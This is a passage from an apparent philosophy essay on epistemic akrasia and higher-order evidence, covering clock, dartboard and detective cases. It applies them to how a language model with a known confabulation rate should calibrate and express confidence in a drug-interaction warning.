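The loss in accuracy can be roughly estimated. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 95% confidence, of which 60 are well supported and true and 40 are confabulated and false. A common score for confidence is the squared difference between the credence and the truth value (1 for a true answer, 0 for a false one), so lower scores are better.

| What the model does | Average score |
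|---|---|
| Keeps 95% for the supported answers and drops to 5% for the others | 0.0025 |
| Lowers every answer to 60% | 0.24 |
| Keeps 95% for every answer | 0.3625 |

Following the advice perfectly gives by far the best score. But a model that tries to follow it and can't tell its supported answers from its confabulations will stay 95% confident in all of them, and score worse than if it had heeded its record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Sophie Horowitz and Schoenfield the point that heeding self-doubt predictably leads ideally rational thinkers away from the truth. These scores fit that point, because a model that confabulates 40 of 100 answers is not ideally rational.

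Weatherson denies that his view offers no guidance, and he also argues that rival views offer less than they seem to. In the book, he holds that people aren't always in a position to know what their evidence is, and he uses this both to defend akrasia and to question whether even expected values can guide anyone. Bradley (2026) lists him among several philosophers who argue that internalism loses its main motivation once we give up the Cartesian picture of self-knowledge. Russell also wonders whether his own advice, to do the best you can, offers any guidance. But Weatherson's reply works less well for language models, because a model that has just estimated its error rate at 40% has that figure available and could follow the instruction "lower your confidence to 60%".

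His distinction between belief and action restores some of the guidance. The informed model could stay confident and still tell the user to ask a pharmacist, just as Nora should ask a colleague. The confabulating model could follow the same policy without knowing that it had confabulated. Someone would have to look beyond the models' reports to find out which one was entitled to its 95% confidence, for instance by checking the leaflet or searching the training text for anything that supports the warning.

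## Cases where evidence is uncertain about what it supports

Lasonen-Aarnio and Weatherson both ask whether a warning about someone's reasoning should change her belief. A third defence of level-splitting doesn't involve a warning. According to this defence, ordinary limits on what people can see imply that a rational person must sometimes be more confident of something than she estimates it is rational to be. If the argument works, a person's confidence can differ from her assessment of how confident she should be without her having made a mistake, and the drug model's mismatch might be an example.

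### The unmarked clock

Timothy Williamson's example is a clock with a single hand and no marks on its face. In a simple version, the hand can stop at any of 60 positions, and you glance at it when it is at 20. Your eyesight lets you rule out everything except 19, 20 and 21. Suppose your rational credences are 0.5 for 20 and 0.25 each for 19 and 21.

Your eyesight works the same way wherever the hand is. If the hand were at 19, you should be 0.5 confident that it was at 19 and only 0.25 confident that it was at 20. So how confident you should be that it is at 20 depends on where it is, which you don't know for certain:

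| Where the hand might be | Your credence that it is there | How confident you should be in "20" if it is there |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 21 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Your expected value for the rational credence in "20" is the average of the last column weighted by the middle column, which is 0.0625 + 0.25 + 0.0625 = 0.375. Your credence is 0.5, which is rational by hypothesis. If you lowered it to 0.375 to match your expectation, you would be less confident than your evidence warrants.

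You can't infer that the hand is at 20 from noticing that you are 0.5 confident in "20". That inference is good only if you are certain that your credences are the rational ones, and here you shouldn't be.

The case conflicts with a principle called *Rational Reflection*, which tells you to treat the rational credence as you would treat an expert's opinion. If Cr is your credence and Pr is the rational credence, whatever it may be, then

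Cr(A | Pr(A) = n) = n.

In words, on the supposition that you should be n confident of something, you should be n confident of it. This fails for the clock, though it sounds obvious. The rational credence in "20" is 0.5 only if the hand is at 20, so on the supposition that it is 0.5, you should be certain that the hand is at 20. On the supposition that it is 0.25, the hand must be at 19 or 21, and your credence in "20" should be zero.

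The principle fails because finding out what it is rational to think can be new evidence. The author in Dorst's earlier example is 0.7 confident of his thesis but unsure whether his evidence warrants 0.7 or 0.6. If he learned that it warranted 0.7, he should become 0.8 confident, because he was only 0.7 confident in case his arguments were weak, and he would no longer have that doubt.

Skipper's *Does Rationality Demand Higher-Order Certainty?* gives a short proof by Elga that the conflict is general. Suppose you think a set of credences, P, might be the rational one. Rational Reflection requires that, on the supposition that P is rational, your credence in any claim be whatever P assigns to it. One such claim is that P is rational. On the supposition that P is rational, your credence in this claim is 1, so P must assign it 1 too. Every set of credences that might be rational must therefore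 assign 1 to the claim that it is rational. The clock credences don't, because they are rational only if the hand is at 20, and they assign that a probability of 0.5. So either Rational Reflection is false or rational people are never uncertain about what it is rational to think.

### Improbable knowing

Williamson also argues for *improbable knowing*, in which you know something even though your evidence makes it improbable that you know it. *The Rationality of Epistemic Akrasia* (Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio, 2021) describes a case that can illustrate this. A pointer is set to one of 100 positions on a circle. If it is at 15, you see it well enough to know that it is at 14, 15 or 16. If it is anywhere else, you see it so badly that you can rule out only the position directly opposite.

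The pointer is at 15. You know that it is at 14, 15 or 16, so you should be certain of this. But if it were at either of two of those positions, you would be able to see almost nothing, and the claim would be only about 3% likely on your evidence. On your actual evidence, there is a two-thirds chance that the pointer is at one of those two positions, so you should expect the rational credence in the claim to be about 0.35 on average, even though you know it is true.

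This would suit a level-splitter, since it combines knowledge with serious and reasonable self-doubt. It relies on Williamson's view that whatever you know is part of your evidence and has probability 1. If your evidence were only how the pointer looks, and it could look the same at all three positions, the rational credences would be the same at all three, so there would be no mismatch.

### Horowitz's dartboard

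Sophie Horowitz adapted the clock into a case with a starker mismatch. A magnetic dartboard holds darts only at grid points one inch apart. You throw a dart, and it lands at ⟨3,3⟩. You can tell that it landed either there or at one of the four points directly above, below, left or right of there, but not which. Let Ring be the claim that it landed at one of those four points.

If the five points are equally likely, you should be 0.8 confident in Ring. But if the dart is actually on an outer point, such as ⟨3,2⟩, you can't distinguish that point from its own four neighbors. Of these five points, only ⟨3,2⟩ is in the ring around ⟨3,3⟩, so you should be only 0.2 confident in Ring. The expected rational credence in Ring is therefore (0.2 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.32. You are 0.8 confident in Ring and also 0.8 confident that you should be only 0.2 confident in it.

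Horowitz accepts that this is rational, although she thinks akratic states usually aren't. Her explanation is that evidence normally points toward the truth, but here it points away from it. Among the five possibilities, your evidence supports Ring only if the dart is at the center, where Ring is false, and counts against Ring at the other four positions, where it is true. So if you think Ring is probably true, you should also think your evidence probably doesn't support it. On her account, such a mismatch is acceptable when you should expect your evidence to mislead you in this way.

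Hawthorne and colleagues argue that this condition is too narrow. They return to the circle of 100 points, but now you can always locate the pointer to within two places. It is at 10, so you know it is between 8 and 12. Consider the odd claim that it is at 8, 10, 12 or 14:

| Where the pointer might be | Is the claim true? | How confident you should be in the claim if the pointer is there |
|---|---|---|
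| 8 | Yes | 0.4 |
| 9 | No | 0.4 |
| 10 | Yes | 0.6 |
| 11 | No | 0.4 |
| 12 | Yes | 0.6 |

With the pointer at 10, you should be 0.6 confident in the claim. You should also be 0.6 confident that your confidence should be only 0.4, because 0.4 is the right level when the pointer is at 8, 9 or 11. The evidence favors the right answer at all five positions except 8, so the mismatch can't come from expecting the evidence to mislead you.

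The mismatch is fairly small, between a credence of 0.6 and an expected rational credence of 0.48. It also isn't likely that the claim is both true and unlikely on your evidence, since that happens only at 8. Horowitz could restrict her condition to cases where that combination is likely. But Hawthorne and colleagues point out that the condition would then hold trivially. If a claim is probably both true and unlikely on your evidence, it must be unlikely on your evidence in most of the live cases where it is true. The restricted condition therefore wouldn't explain why some mismatches are rational and others aren't.

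Ignorance doesn't explain the mismatch either, because the mismatch also arises for a claim you know and should be certain of, that the dart is at one of the five points. If the dart is on an outer point, your evidence leaves five points open and only two of them are among the original five, so the claim is only 0.4 likely on your evidence. You are 0.8 confident that the dart is on an outer point. Hawthorne and colleagues get the same result in three dimensions by imagining someone who can locate herself only to within a sphere. Most of a sphere's volume lies close enough to its surface to produce the mismatch.

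### Weaker principles

One could accept these cases and still want some link between confidence and self-assessment. Elga proposed replacing Rational Reflection with a principle that allows for what you learn when you find out which credences are rational:

Cr(A | P is rational) = P(A | P is rational).

If you suppose that P is the rational set of credences, you should adopt what P would become after taking that fact into account, rather than P itself. The clock case satisfies this principle. If you suppose that the credences appropriate to 19 are the rational ones, you are certain that the hand is at 19, and updating those credences on the same supposition also gives certainty that it is at 19.

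Dorst shows that Elga's principle is too permissive to capture what seems wrong with akrasia. In one example, two sycophants, Sybil and Phan, are each 0.9 confident that the other is the rational one. If Sybil's credences are in fact rational, she should be 0.9 confident that Phan is rational, and also 0.9 confident that she should instead be 0.9 confident that he isn't. Elga's principle allows this because the two would agree about everything if they learned which of them was rational.

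A different weakening, which Dorst calls Simple Trust, replaces the exact figure with a minimum:

Cr(A | Pr(A) ≥ n) ≥ n.

Under Simple Trust, on the supposition that you should be at least 0.7 confident of something, you should be at least 0.7 confident of it. This allows a lot of uncertainty about what is rational but limits how far confidence and self-assessment can diverge. If your evidence warrants a credence of at least *s* that the rational credence in a claim is at least *t*, your credence in the claim must be at least *s* × *t*. The sycophants break this rule. Sybil would have to be at least 0.81 confident that Phan isn't rational, but her credence in that is 0.1.

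The drug model would probably break it too. If the model were 90% sure that it should assign at least a 40% chance to its warning being wrong, it would have to assign at least a 36% chance, so it could be at most 64% confident in the warning.

But the dartboard credences also violate Simple Trust. You are 0.8 confident that you should be 0.8 confident that the dart is *not* on the ring, so Simple Trust requires you to be at least 0.64 confident that it isn't. Your credence is only 0.2. One must therefore either deny that the dartboard credences are rational or give up Simple Trust, perhaps for a still weaker principle.

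In *Enkrasia or evidentialism?*, Lasonen-Aarnio starts from the view that beliefs are rational when they match what the evidence supports. Clock cases persuade her that evidence can be badly misleading about what it consists in. A person who follows such evidence, both on the original question and on what the evidence supports, will be akratic, which means they will believe something while also believing that their evidence doesn't support it. Lasonen-Aarnio doesn't see how following one's evidence perfectly could make one irrational.

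She thinks other theories of rational belief would face the same problem. Whatever feature makes a belief rational, some false beliefs can have it, and it would be strange if false beliefs about which beliefs are rational never could. Suppose we add a second requirement, so that you may believe something only if it is likely on your evidence and the chance that it isn't likely is at most 50%. A belief could meet both requirements even though misleading evidence made it 95% likely that it failed the second. You would then be permitted to hold the belief and also to believe that you weren't permitted to hold it.

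Lasonen-Aarnio also shows that two natural ways of avoiding akrasia conflict. Suppose believing something requires a credence of at least 0.9, and you know this. You are 0.9 confident that the rational credence in some claim is 0.89, and 0.1 confident that it is 0.99. The expected value of the rational credence is then exactly 0.9. If you adopt that credence, you believe the claim while being 0.9 confident that you shouldn't.

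This defence doesn't cover every akratic belief. If someone knows her evidence doesn't support astrology but believes in it anyway, she is not following her evidence, and Lasonen-Aarnio counts her belief as irrational. The defence would cover the drug model only if the model's evidence really supported its warning.

### Whether rational people can be uncertain about what is rational

Other philosophers keep Rational Reflection and deny that rational people are uncertain about what they should think. Skipper defends this view with the example of Miss Modest, who has good evidence that she is more intelligent than average. She then reads that most people overrate themselves. It seems she should take this seriously, but if she were already certain that her confidence was rational, she could dismiss it as misleading.

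Skipper replies that the person in this example can be certain of what her *total* evidence supports while being unsure of what her first-order evidence supports. At first she might be evenly divided over whether her first-order evidence supports a credence of 80% or 90%, so her credence should be 85%. After reading about the bias, she might be evenly divided between 20% and 30%, so it should drop to 25%. At each stage she can be certain that her credence is right, because it takes all her doubts about herself into account.

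This reply is attractive, but it works only if Miss Modest's doubts eventually end. She may have corrected too much for the bias, and she may also be wrong about how much people overcorrect. Skipper conjectures that if she keeps correcting at ever higher levels, the results will approach a single figure, and that her total evidence will make it certain what that figure is. He admits that he can't defend this conjecture independently.

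Skipper also admits that his view conflicts with conditionalization, the standard rule for updating credences. If Miss Modest once had only her first-order evidence, she should have been certain then of what it supported. Conditionalizing on new evidence never removes certainty, so she should still be certain, and the news about the bias should have no effect. Skipper's best suggestion is that nobody ever has only first-order evidence, because people always have some evidence about their own abilities.

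Dorst uses a case of disagreement to argue that uncertainty about what the evidence supports is rational. Two judges have heard the same case, and each knows that the other has the same evidence, the same standards of reasoning and no other way of finding out the truth. If one judge were certain of what the evidence supported, she could learn nothing from the other's verdict about whether the defendant was liable. Most people think the verdict should change her opinion at least slightly, so she can't rationally have been certain. Skipper could reply that she learns about the first-order evidence from the other verdict, and he allows her to be unsure about that evidence. So the disagreement case doesn't clearly settle whether the uncertainty is rational, and much depends on Skipper's conjecture.

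Salow, in *Elusive Externalism*, takes a more moderate position. In his example, you are looking at either a red wall or a white wall under a red light. He supposes that if the wall is red, you can see that it is, and your evidence makes this certain. If it is white, your evidence is only that it looks red, which makes it 90% likely to be red. In that case, you should be 90% confident that the wall is red, but you should expect your evidence to support this to degree (0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 1) = 0.99.

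Salow accepts that people can have evidence like this, but he denies that anyone can follow it and end up akratic. He compares this evidence to evidence for "it's raining, but I don't believe that it is". You might have excellent evidence for this if you haven't yet thought about the weather. But once you believe that it's raining, the second half is no longer true and your evidence no longer supports it. He thinks something similar happens with the wall, because taking the possibility of trick lighting seriously changes what counts as your evidence.

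His solution covers only cases where something isn't part of your evidence and you can't tell that it isn't. He sees no obvious way to extend it to cases that depend on the limits of eyesight, such as the clock case, or to misleading evidence about what supports what. For the latter, he refers to others, including Declan Smithies, who have developed ways to deny that such evidence is possible.

Lasonen-Aarnio thinks almost any account of evidence faces a version of Williamson's argument. A defender of certainty could say that your evidence in the clock case is your visual experience, and that you know what that experience is. But if people can't tell exactly where the hand is, it is hard to see why they could always tell exactly how it looks to them.

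### Whether the drug case has this structure

Like someone looking at the clock, the drug model may not know what its evidence is, because it can't inspect what it retained from training. Lasonen-Aarnio notes that Williamson's formal models represent only this kind of uncertainty and treat what any given body of evidence supports as certain. To fit these formal models, the drug model would have to doubt whether it has the relevant pharmacology, not whether that pharmacology supports the warning.

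But this kind of uncertainty needn't produce a large gap. Suppose the model's recollections come in grades of strength. Its recollection of this interaction warrants 95% confidence, and the neighboring grades warrant 90% and 100%. If the model can identify the recollection's grade only to within one step, the credence it expects to be rational must lie between 90% and 100%, far above 60%.

The gaps in the clock and dartboard cases are larger because the claims distinguish positions about as close together as the person can tell apart by sight. If you ask instead whether the hand is between 10 and 30, you should be certain that the answer is yes, whichever of the three positions you can't rule out is the actual one, so the gap disappears. Whether two medicines are dangerous together is not a question about exactly which evidence the model has.

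The model could have a gap between 95% and 60% only if it couldn't distinguish very different bodies of evidence. Suppose it either has sound pharmacology about the pair, which warrants 95% credence, or has nothing relevant, which warrants 50%. If it expects the rational credence to be 60%, it must think there is only about a 22% chance that it has the pharmacology. By the same averaging as in Aisha's case, its 95% credence then requires it to be at least about 94% confident in the warning even supposing it has nothing relevant.

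The dartboard case gives a reason for this sort of confidence. A dart on an outer point makes Ring true and changes which points you can rule out, so Ring tends to be true just when your evidence doesn't support it. A dangerous drug interaction has no similar connection to missing pharmacology. People are probably more likely to have written about an interaction if it is real, so the model should expect its evidence to point toward the truth. Horowitz's exception therefore doesn't apply. Hawthorne and colleagues show that her exception is too narrow, but most of their examples also depend on the overlap among positions a person can't rule out.

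The pointer at 15 is a more promising case for a level-splitter. Perhaps the model's evidence rules out every possibility in which the two medicines are safe together, but doesn't rule out that its evidence is poor. The model would then know that they are dangerous, even though its evidence made it improbable that it knew. This is coherent, and it would justify even more than 95% confidence. But in the pointer case we stipulate that the person knows, whereas the dispute about the drug model is partly over whether it can know something by recall when 40% of its answers in the domain are wrong.

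Another example from Hawthorne and colleagues is closer to learning an error rate from an outside source. The hand of an unmarked clock points to 3, and you can locate it to within one hour, so you know that it is between 2 and 4. A generally reliable person tells you, wrongly, that you can locate it only to within about two hours. If that were true, you would know only that the hand was between 1 and 5. Suppose you are justified in believing something whenever you don't know that you don't know it. Then you are justified in believing both that the hand is between 2 and 4 and that you aren't justified in believing this. Hawthorne and colleagues find nothing especially odd about a person in this situation.

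Someone who thinks that self-doubt defeats belief will reply that the testimony takes away your knowledge, at least until you check. Even if it doesn't, the example provides more information than the drug model's record. If you are told how well you can see, you can work out what you would know at each position of the hand, and therefore which claims the false testimony affects. The model can learn from a 40% error rate how often its answers are false, but not which bodies of evidence it might have or how much confidence each would justify. Without that information, nobody can derive a gap of 35 points, or any other size, between the model's credence and the credence it should expect to be rational.

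## The objection from akratic incoherence

Defenders of level-splitting consider separately whether the person has enough support for each attitude. Critics reply that someone who holds both attitudes has to use them together in thinking and acting. Sophie Horowitz's Sleepy Detective case, which Leon quotes in *Has Horowitz Split Level-Splitting?*, shows how bad the results can be.

### The Sleepy Detective

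Sam is a police detective looking for a jewel thief. He knows his evidence will strongly support the guilt of one of his many suspects. Late one night, after hours of cracking codes and studying photographs and letters, he concludes that the thief is Lucy. He has read the evidence correctly, but when he phones his partner, Alex, she tells him that his late-night reasoning was sloppy nine times out of the last ten. On those nights he was very confident, but almost always wrong about what the evidence supported. Sam rationally trusts her.

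According to level-splitters, Sam should stay confident that Lucy is guilty and also become confident that his evidence doesn't support this. Suppose he is 95% sure of her guilt and 90% sure that his evidence doesn't support it. By the laws of probability, he must then be at least 85% sure that both are true. He also knows that his evidence strongly supports somebody's guilt. If there was only one thief, he should think that his evidence probably incriminates an innocent person, and that he was lucky to misread it in a way that led him to Lucy.

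Nothing Alex said justifies this conclusion. She told Sam about his reasoning, and how well he reasons has no bearing on whether the letters point to the real thief. Horowitz makes the same point with a version in which Alex tells Sam that his coffee contains a drug that distorts reasoning. It would be absurd for Sam to infer from this that his evidence is misleading.

Leon agrees that the inference is absurd but denies that a level-splitter has to make it. Sam could suspend judgment about whether his evidence points toward the truth, or he could become less confident that Lucy is guilty. But becoming less confident means giving up level-splitting, and suspending judgment only reduces the problem. If Sam is 95% sure that Lucy did it and 50% sure that his evidence supports this, he must still be at least 45% confident that she did it and that his evidence fails to support it.

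Sam's actions would be strange too. Suppose someone offers him a bet that pays $10 if Lucy is guilty and costs him $90 if she isn't. With a credence of 95%, he should expect to gain $5 on average, so he should accept. But suppose he also thinks his evidence supports only a 10% credence in her guilt, which would give the bet an expected loss of $80. He would then be accepting a bet that he thinks his evidence shows to be terrible. If a colleague asked him why, he couldn't cite the codes and letters, and he has no other evidence.

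Weatherson's point that a duty of care can require more than a rational belief doesn't help much here, because Sam owes nobody such a duty when he makes a small private bet. The level-splitter has to either explain why Sam shouldn't take the bet or concede that he may.

*Epistemic Akrasia and Treacherous Propositions* argues that the connection between truth and positive epistemic statuses explains what is wrong with akrasia as a way of believing, and that akrasia's odd consequences for action and assertion don't. Horowitz's own explanation is similar. Sam believes that Lucy is guilty and that his evidence doesn't support her guilt. These beliefs don't contradict each other, and Alex could coherently hold both if she had evidence of her own against Lucy. But as Horowitz (2014) argues in *Evidence as a guide to truth*, our best chance of finding out what the world is like is to believe what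 our evidence supports. If Sam accepts this, his judgment about the evidence gives him a reason to doubt Lucy's guilt, which he is ignoring.

Horowitz makes an exception for cases like the dartboard, where people should expect their evidence to mislead them, but Sam has no reason to expect this. Hawthorne and colleagues think the case against general bans on akrasia is "surprisingly strong", but most of their examples depend on limits to what a person can see, and Sam has the codes and letters in front of him.

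### Titelbaum's argument from the ban on akrasia

If akrasia is always irrational, level-splitting is false, but what should replace it is less obvious. In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Titelbaum argues that the ban on akrasia leads to the right-reason view. His version of the ban, the *Akratic Principle*, is that no situation rationally permits someone to have an attitude while believing that rationality forbids it in their situation. For Titelbaum, a situation permits a combination of attitudes if nothing is rationally wrong with the combination as a whole, and it requires an attitude if every permitted combination includes it.

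Suppose that Sam's situation requires him to believe that Lucy is guilty, but also permits him to believe that rationality forbids that belief. Then some flawless combination of attitudes includes the second belief. If the combination leaves out the belief that Lucy is guilty, it lacks something rationality requires. If it includes both beliefs, it is akratic. Either way, it isn't flawless. Therefore, if rationality requires Sam to believe that Lucy is guilty, it cannot also permit him to believe that it forbids this, however trustworthy Alex may be.

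This result is surprising because the premise only says that attitudes must fit together, but the conclusion rules out a particular belief and implies that nobody's total evidence could ever support it. To explain why, Titelbaum considers the rule that you should believe whatever a reliable source tells you. A reliable source might tell you that rationality forbids believing anything on someone else's word. If you followed the rule and believed her, you would have a belief that you thought irrational, so the rule needs an exception.

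An exception for testimony that contradicts the rule isn't enough. A reliable source could tell you that either rationality forbids believing testimony or you have no hands. That claim doesn't contradict the rule, so you should believe it. Since you can see your hands, you infer that rationality forbids believing testimony, and you are akratic again. Titelbaum concludes that no rule of rationality can permit false beliefs about what rationality requires, in your own situation or any other. He suggests that everyone has a justification for the true beliefs, which they can find by reflection and which no empirical evidence can outweigh.

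Titelbaum's conclusion is hard to accept in some cases of disagreement. In one case, Greg solves an arithmetic problem correctly, and then a thousand expert mathematicians tell him that his answer is wrong. Titelbaum's view implies that Greg would make a rational mistake if he gave up his answer. Titelbaum admits that this "feels preposterous". But he thinks that the ban on akrasia is part of what it means for rationality to set standards, and that our intuition about the mathematicians comes from generalizing too far from ordinary testimony. He also allows that Greg might be in a dilemma, where every available response is flawed.

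The ban itself doesn't settle which attitude to give up. Titelbaum's first argument depends on the premise that rationality still requires Sam's belief in Lucy's guilt after Alex's warning, which calibrationists deny. Alex's testimony is part of Sam's situation, and it may change what he should believe about Lucy. A calibrationist can therefore accept Titelbaum's inference and argue from its contrapositive, that if Sam may believe rationality forbids his confidence in Lucy's guilt, then rationality doesn't require that confidence.

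Titelbaum replies that the experts' claim is about the original evidence. If Sam believed Alex, he would think that the codes and letters never supported Lucy's guilt, even before Alex spoke. That would be a false belief about what rationality required of him then, and Titelbaum's second argument rules out such beliefs. But the argument is about outright belief, and a calibrationist could say that Sam should only become less certain about what his evidence supported. That would be a mistake only if rationality requires certainty about such matters, and Titelbaum doesn't commit himself to that.

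### Restoring coherence in the drug case

If the drug model gives its warning but also judges that its grounds don't support the warning, it could restore coherence by withdrawing either the warning or the judgment.

Suppose the user has pasted in a leaflet that supports the warning, and the model has read it correctly. A trusted evaluator then wrongly tells the model that the leaflet doesn't support the warning. On Titelbaum's view, the model should reject the evaluator's claim and keep the warning, because it can work out by reflection what the leaflet supports. Calibrationists think the model should lower its confidence in the warning by an amount that depends on the model's record and the evaluator's.

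Titelbaum's argument is less helpful if the model relies on recall. It doesn't cover mistakes about what someone's situation contains, such as a false belief about what was written on a napkin. A model that can't inspect what it retained from training could make this kind of mistake about its own evidence. The argument therefore doesn't rule out the model's judging that it lacked good grounds, and the model could avoid akrasia by withdrawing the warning. Nor does the argument count against the 40% error estimate, which is an empirical claim.

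Now suppose the interaction isn't in the leaflet and the model made it up. The model should withdraw the warning. It would be just as coherent if it withdrew the criticism instead, but the user would then get an invented warning with no sign of doubt. So if developers trained a model only to avoid the combination, they might teach it to stop mentioning its doubts without making its warnings any better supported.

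### Replies in defense of akrasia

Allen Coates defends rational akrasia with a case about Holmes and Watson. If Holmes, an expert, mistakenly tells his assistant Watson that Watson has reasoned badly, Watson can have good evidence for his conclusion and also good evidence that he shouldn't believe it. If he follows the evidence on both questions, he will be akratic.

This explains how someone could come to have both attitudes, but it doesn't explain how Sam could sensibly reason from them together. Coates could say that good evidence for each of two beliefs doesn't always entitle you to believe that both are true, as the preface paradox suggests. That is plausible for the 500 claims in a book, because small doubts about each claim add up. But Sam has only two beliefs to combine, and if his credences in them are 95% and 90%, he should be at least 85% confident that both are true.

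Weatherson's argument by analogy relies on Frances, who should lie to save her flatmate even though her professors have given her good reason to believe that lying is wrong. Titelbaum doubts that her reasons for belief can be so neatly separated from her reasons for action. The professors know a lot about ethics, have thought hard about such cases and have often been right. If these are reasons for Frances to believe what they say, they are also reasons to act on it. Likewise, whatever makes it rational for her to lie should count against their claim that lying is wrong.

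Weatherson could reply that he is talking about what Frances *should* do, which may depend on facts she isn't in a position to know. Titelbaum accepts that people can have reasons of this kind. Bernard Williams describes a man who wants to drink a glass of petrol that he believes is gin. He has a reason not to drink it, but he has no reason to believe that it is petrol, and drinking it wouldn't be irrational. So even if Frances should do something that she should believe is wrong, it doesn't follow that akrasia is rational.

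Weatherson also defends akrasia on the grounds that people can't always know what their evidence is. This defense is hard to apply to Sam, who knows which codes, photographs and letters he has.

Claire Field gives a different reason to tolerate incoherence. She argues that it can be valuable where people easily acquire justified but false beliefs about what rationality requires, because insisting on coherence there could let a mistake about rationality lead to mistakes in their other beliefs. For example, if the evaluator in the leaflet case regularly misled models about their reasoning, a model that accepted the evaluator's criticism but kept its own warnings would give users better information than a model that withdrew them. But this depends on the warnings being better supported than the criticism. If the evaluator was usually right, the same policy would preserve the model's errors.

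### Christensen's acceptance of some akrasia

Christensen (2016), in *Disagreement, Drugs, etc*, accepts some akrasia without accepting level-splitting. His main example is Elena, who knows she has taken a drug that makes people judge valid logical arguments of a certain kind invalid, and invalid ones valid, 99% of the time. She looks at a valid argument of this kind, and it seems valid to her. Because she knows about the drug, she becomes 99% confident that the argument is invalid.

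Christensen thinks this is the rational response. He proposes that people should treat their assessment of the evidence like a thermometer reading and correct it for any known faults. In an earlier version, people were to correct whatever credence they had actually formed. But someone who had reasoned badly could follow those instructions perfectly and still end up with an irrational belief. The revised version starts from the credence that the first-order evidence really supports.

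On the revised version, Elena's credence that her argument is valid should be 1% if it is valid and 99% if it is invalid, because the right starting point is the correct verdict and correcting for the drug reverses it. She is 99% confident that the argument is invalid, so she should be 99% confident that the rational credence in its validity is 99%, although her own is 1%.

Elena's akrasia is extreme, but she has no reason to change her mind. If she raised her credence to 99%, she would be confident that the argument was valid even though everything she knows suggests that it isn't. The drug has broken the usual link between rationality and accuracy, so she can expect her belief to be both irrational and accurate. Christensen concludes that akrasia isn't a fault in itself. Thinking that your belief is irrational should lead you to change it only if its irrationality suggests that a different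 belief would be more accurate.

He expects milder akrasia to be common. A medical resident who has been awake for 27 hours might reduce her confidence in a dose from 98% to 80%. That may be the rational level if she assessed the evidence correctly, but the rational level is lower if she misread it. So she should suspect that her confidence is too high. But that doesn't give her a reason to reduce it again, because the 80% already accounts for the chance that she misread the evidence.

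In Sam's case, by contrast, Lucy is probably innocent if his evidence doesn't support her guilt, so his self-criticism does suggest that another belief would be more accurate. Christensen says the kinds of akrasia defended by Coates, Weatherson and Lasonen-Aarnio are irrational.

The drug model can be akratic in the way Christensen describes only after it has adjusted its confidence to account for its error rate. Suppose it knows before it answers that it correctly assesses the evidence on such yes-or-no questions 60% of the time, and that the evidence always points to the right answer. It judges that the medicines are dangerous together and becomes 60% confident of this. On Christensen's proposal, the rational credence that they are dangerous is 60% if the evidence indicates danger and 40% if it indicates safety. The model should therefore expect the rational credence to be (0.6 × 0.6) +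 (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.52 on average. At 60% it is slightly akratic, because its confidence is higher than that average, but this argument doesn't justify staying at 95%.

### Two ways for a model to express doubt

A model may tell a user, "These medicines are dangerous together, but my grounds probably don't support that." Both parts could be true. But by asserting that the medicines are dangerous, the model implies that it has adequate grounds, and it then adds that it probably doesn't. The user can't tell whether to act on the warning or ignore it.

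"These medicines are dangerous together, and I am often wrong about such things" isn't akratic, because the speaker doesn't say that the warning lacks support. The speaker stands by the warning and adds that other answers of the same kind have been false. A pharmacist could sensibly say this while suggesting that you check with a doctor. The statement could still conflict with very high confidence in the warning, as the addition rule shows.

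The akratic statement resembles one that the philosopher G. E. Moore made famous, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves can be true, but nobody can sensibly assert them together. The usual explanation is that people who assert something imply that they believe it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether language models recognize this problem, known as *Moore's paradox*. They told 12 models that someone called Robin had sincerely made a statement, and asked whether it made sense. They used 200 claims, and put each one in a Moorean sentence, a coherent sentence ending "but that's okay", and a contradiction.

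Overall, the models accepted the coherent sentences most often and the contradictions least often, with the Moorean sentences in between. People rank them the same way. The models accepted reworded Moorean sentences no more often than the originals, so they weren't just recognizing familiar wording. Acceptance also depended on context. In one version, Robin reads "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and then adds that she doesn't believe it. Her remark makes sense because someone reading aloud isn't vouching for the words. This context raised the models' acceptance of the Moorean sentence by an average of 53 percentage points when they reasoned before answering and 40 points when they didn't. Acceptance of the coherent sentences rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

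However, the models may have been applying what they had read about the paradox rather than thinking about Robin. Zheng and colleagues also asked them what they could say in various situations and, separately, what situation a speaker might be in, and the two sets of answers didn't match. When the models were the speaker, and believed something was false although their evidence showed it was true, the only thing they would say was that it was false, but as listeners they thought a speaker in this position might also utter the Moorean sentence. Some models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning.

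The study concerned a fictional speaker who denies believing what she says, whereas the drug model says that its grounds are inadequate. It didn't test whether models avoid akratic assertions of their own. The difference matters because philosophers disagree about what assertion requires. If speakers only have to believe what they say, a model that believed its warning could give it and admit to poor grounds without breaking any rule of assertion. If they also need adequate grounds, the admission would mean the model shouldn't have given the warning. When Zheng and colleagues asked models to speak for themselves, the models' choices fit the rule that requires only belief. This is some reason to doubt that recognizing Moore's paradox would keep a model from making akratic assertions.

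### Conflicting answers to separate prompts

A user might instead get the warning in one conversation and the criticism of its grounds in another. This wouldn't show akrasia, even if each reply expressed a belief, because the Akratic Principle applies only to attitudes held at the same time. Sam isn't akratic if he believes on Monday that Lucy is guilty but has stopped believing it by the time he decides on Tuesday that his evidence never supported it. Similarly, a model without access to its earlier warning may no longer accept that warning when it criticizes the evidence for it.

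The criticism might not be a sincere assertion either. A model asked to list everything that could be wrong with an answer may produce objections whether or not it accepts them, much as Robin reads from her worksheet. Similarly, a lawyer isn't akratic just because she finds good arguments for the other side when preparing a case.

A better test would show the model its warning and the information behind it, ask whether that information supports the warning, and then ask whether it stands by what it said. If it withdrew the warning or the criticism, the earlier conflict might have come only from the separate prompts. If it kept both, it would at least be asserting an akratic combination. Experimenters would still need the tests of belief described earlier to find out whether the model also believed that combination.

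## The objection from bootstrapping

The detective Sam is confident that Lucy is the thief, but he doubts his late-night reasoning. If he may keep that confidence, he can also use it against the doubts. He can argue that Lucy did it and that he concluded she did it, so last night's reasoning led him to the right person. After enough nights like this, he can credit himself with an excellent record without having independently checked any of his conclusions. This is *bootstrapping*, using a method's own outputs as evidence that the method is reliable.

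### Checking a gauge against itself

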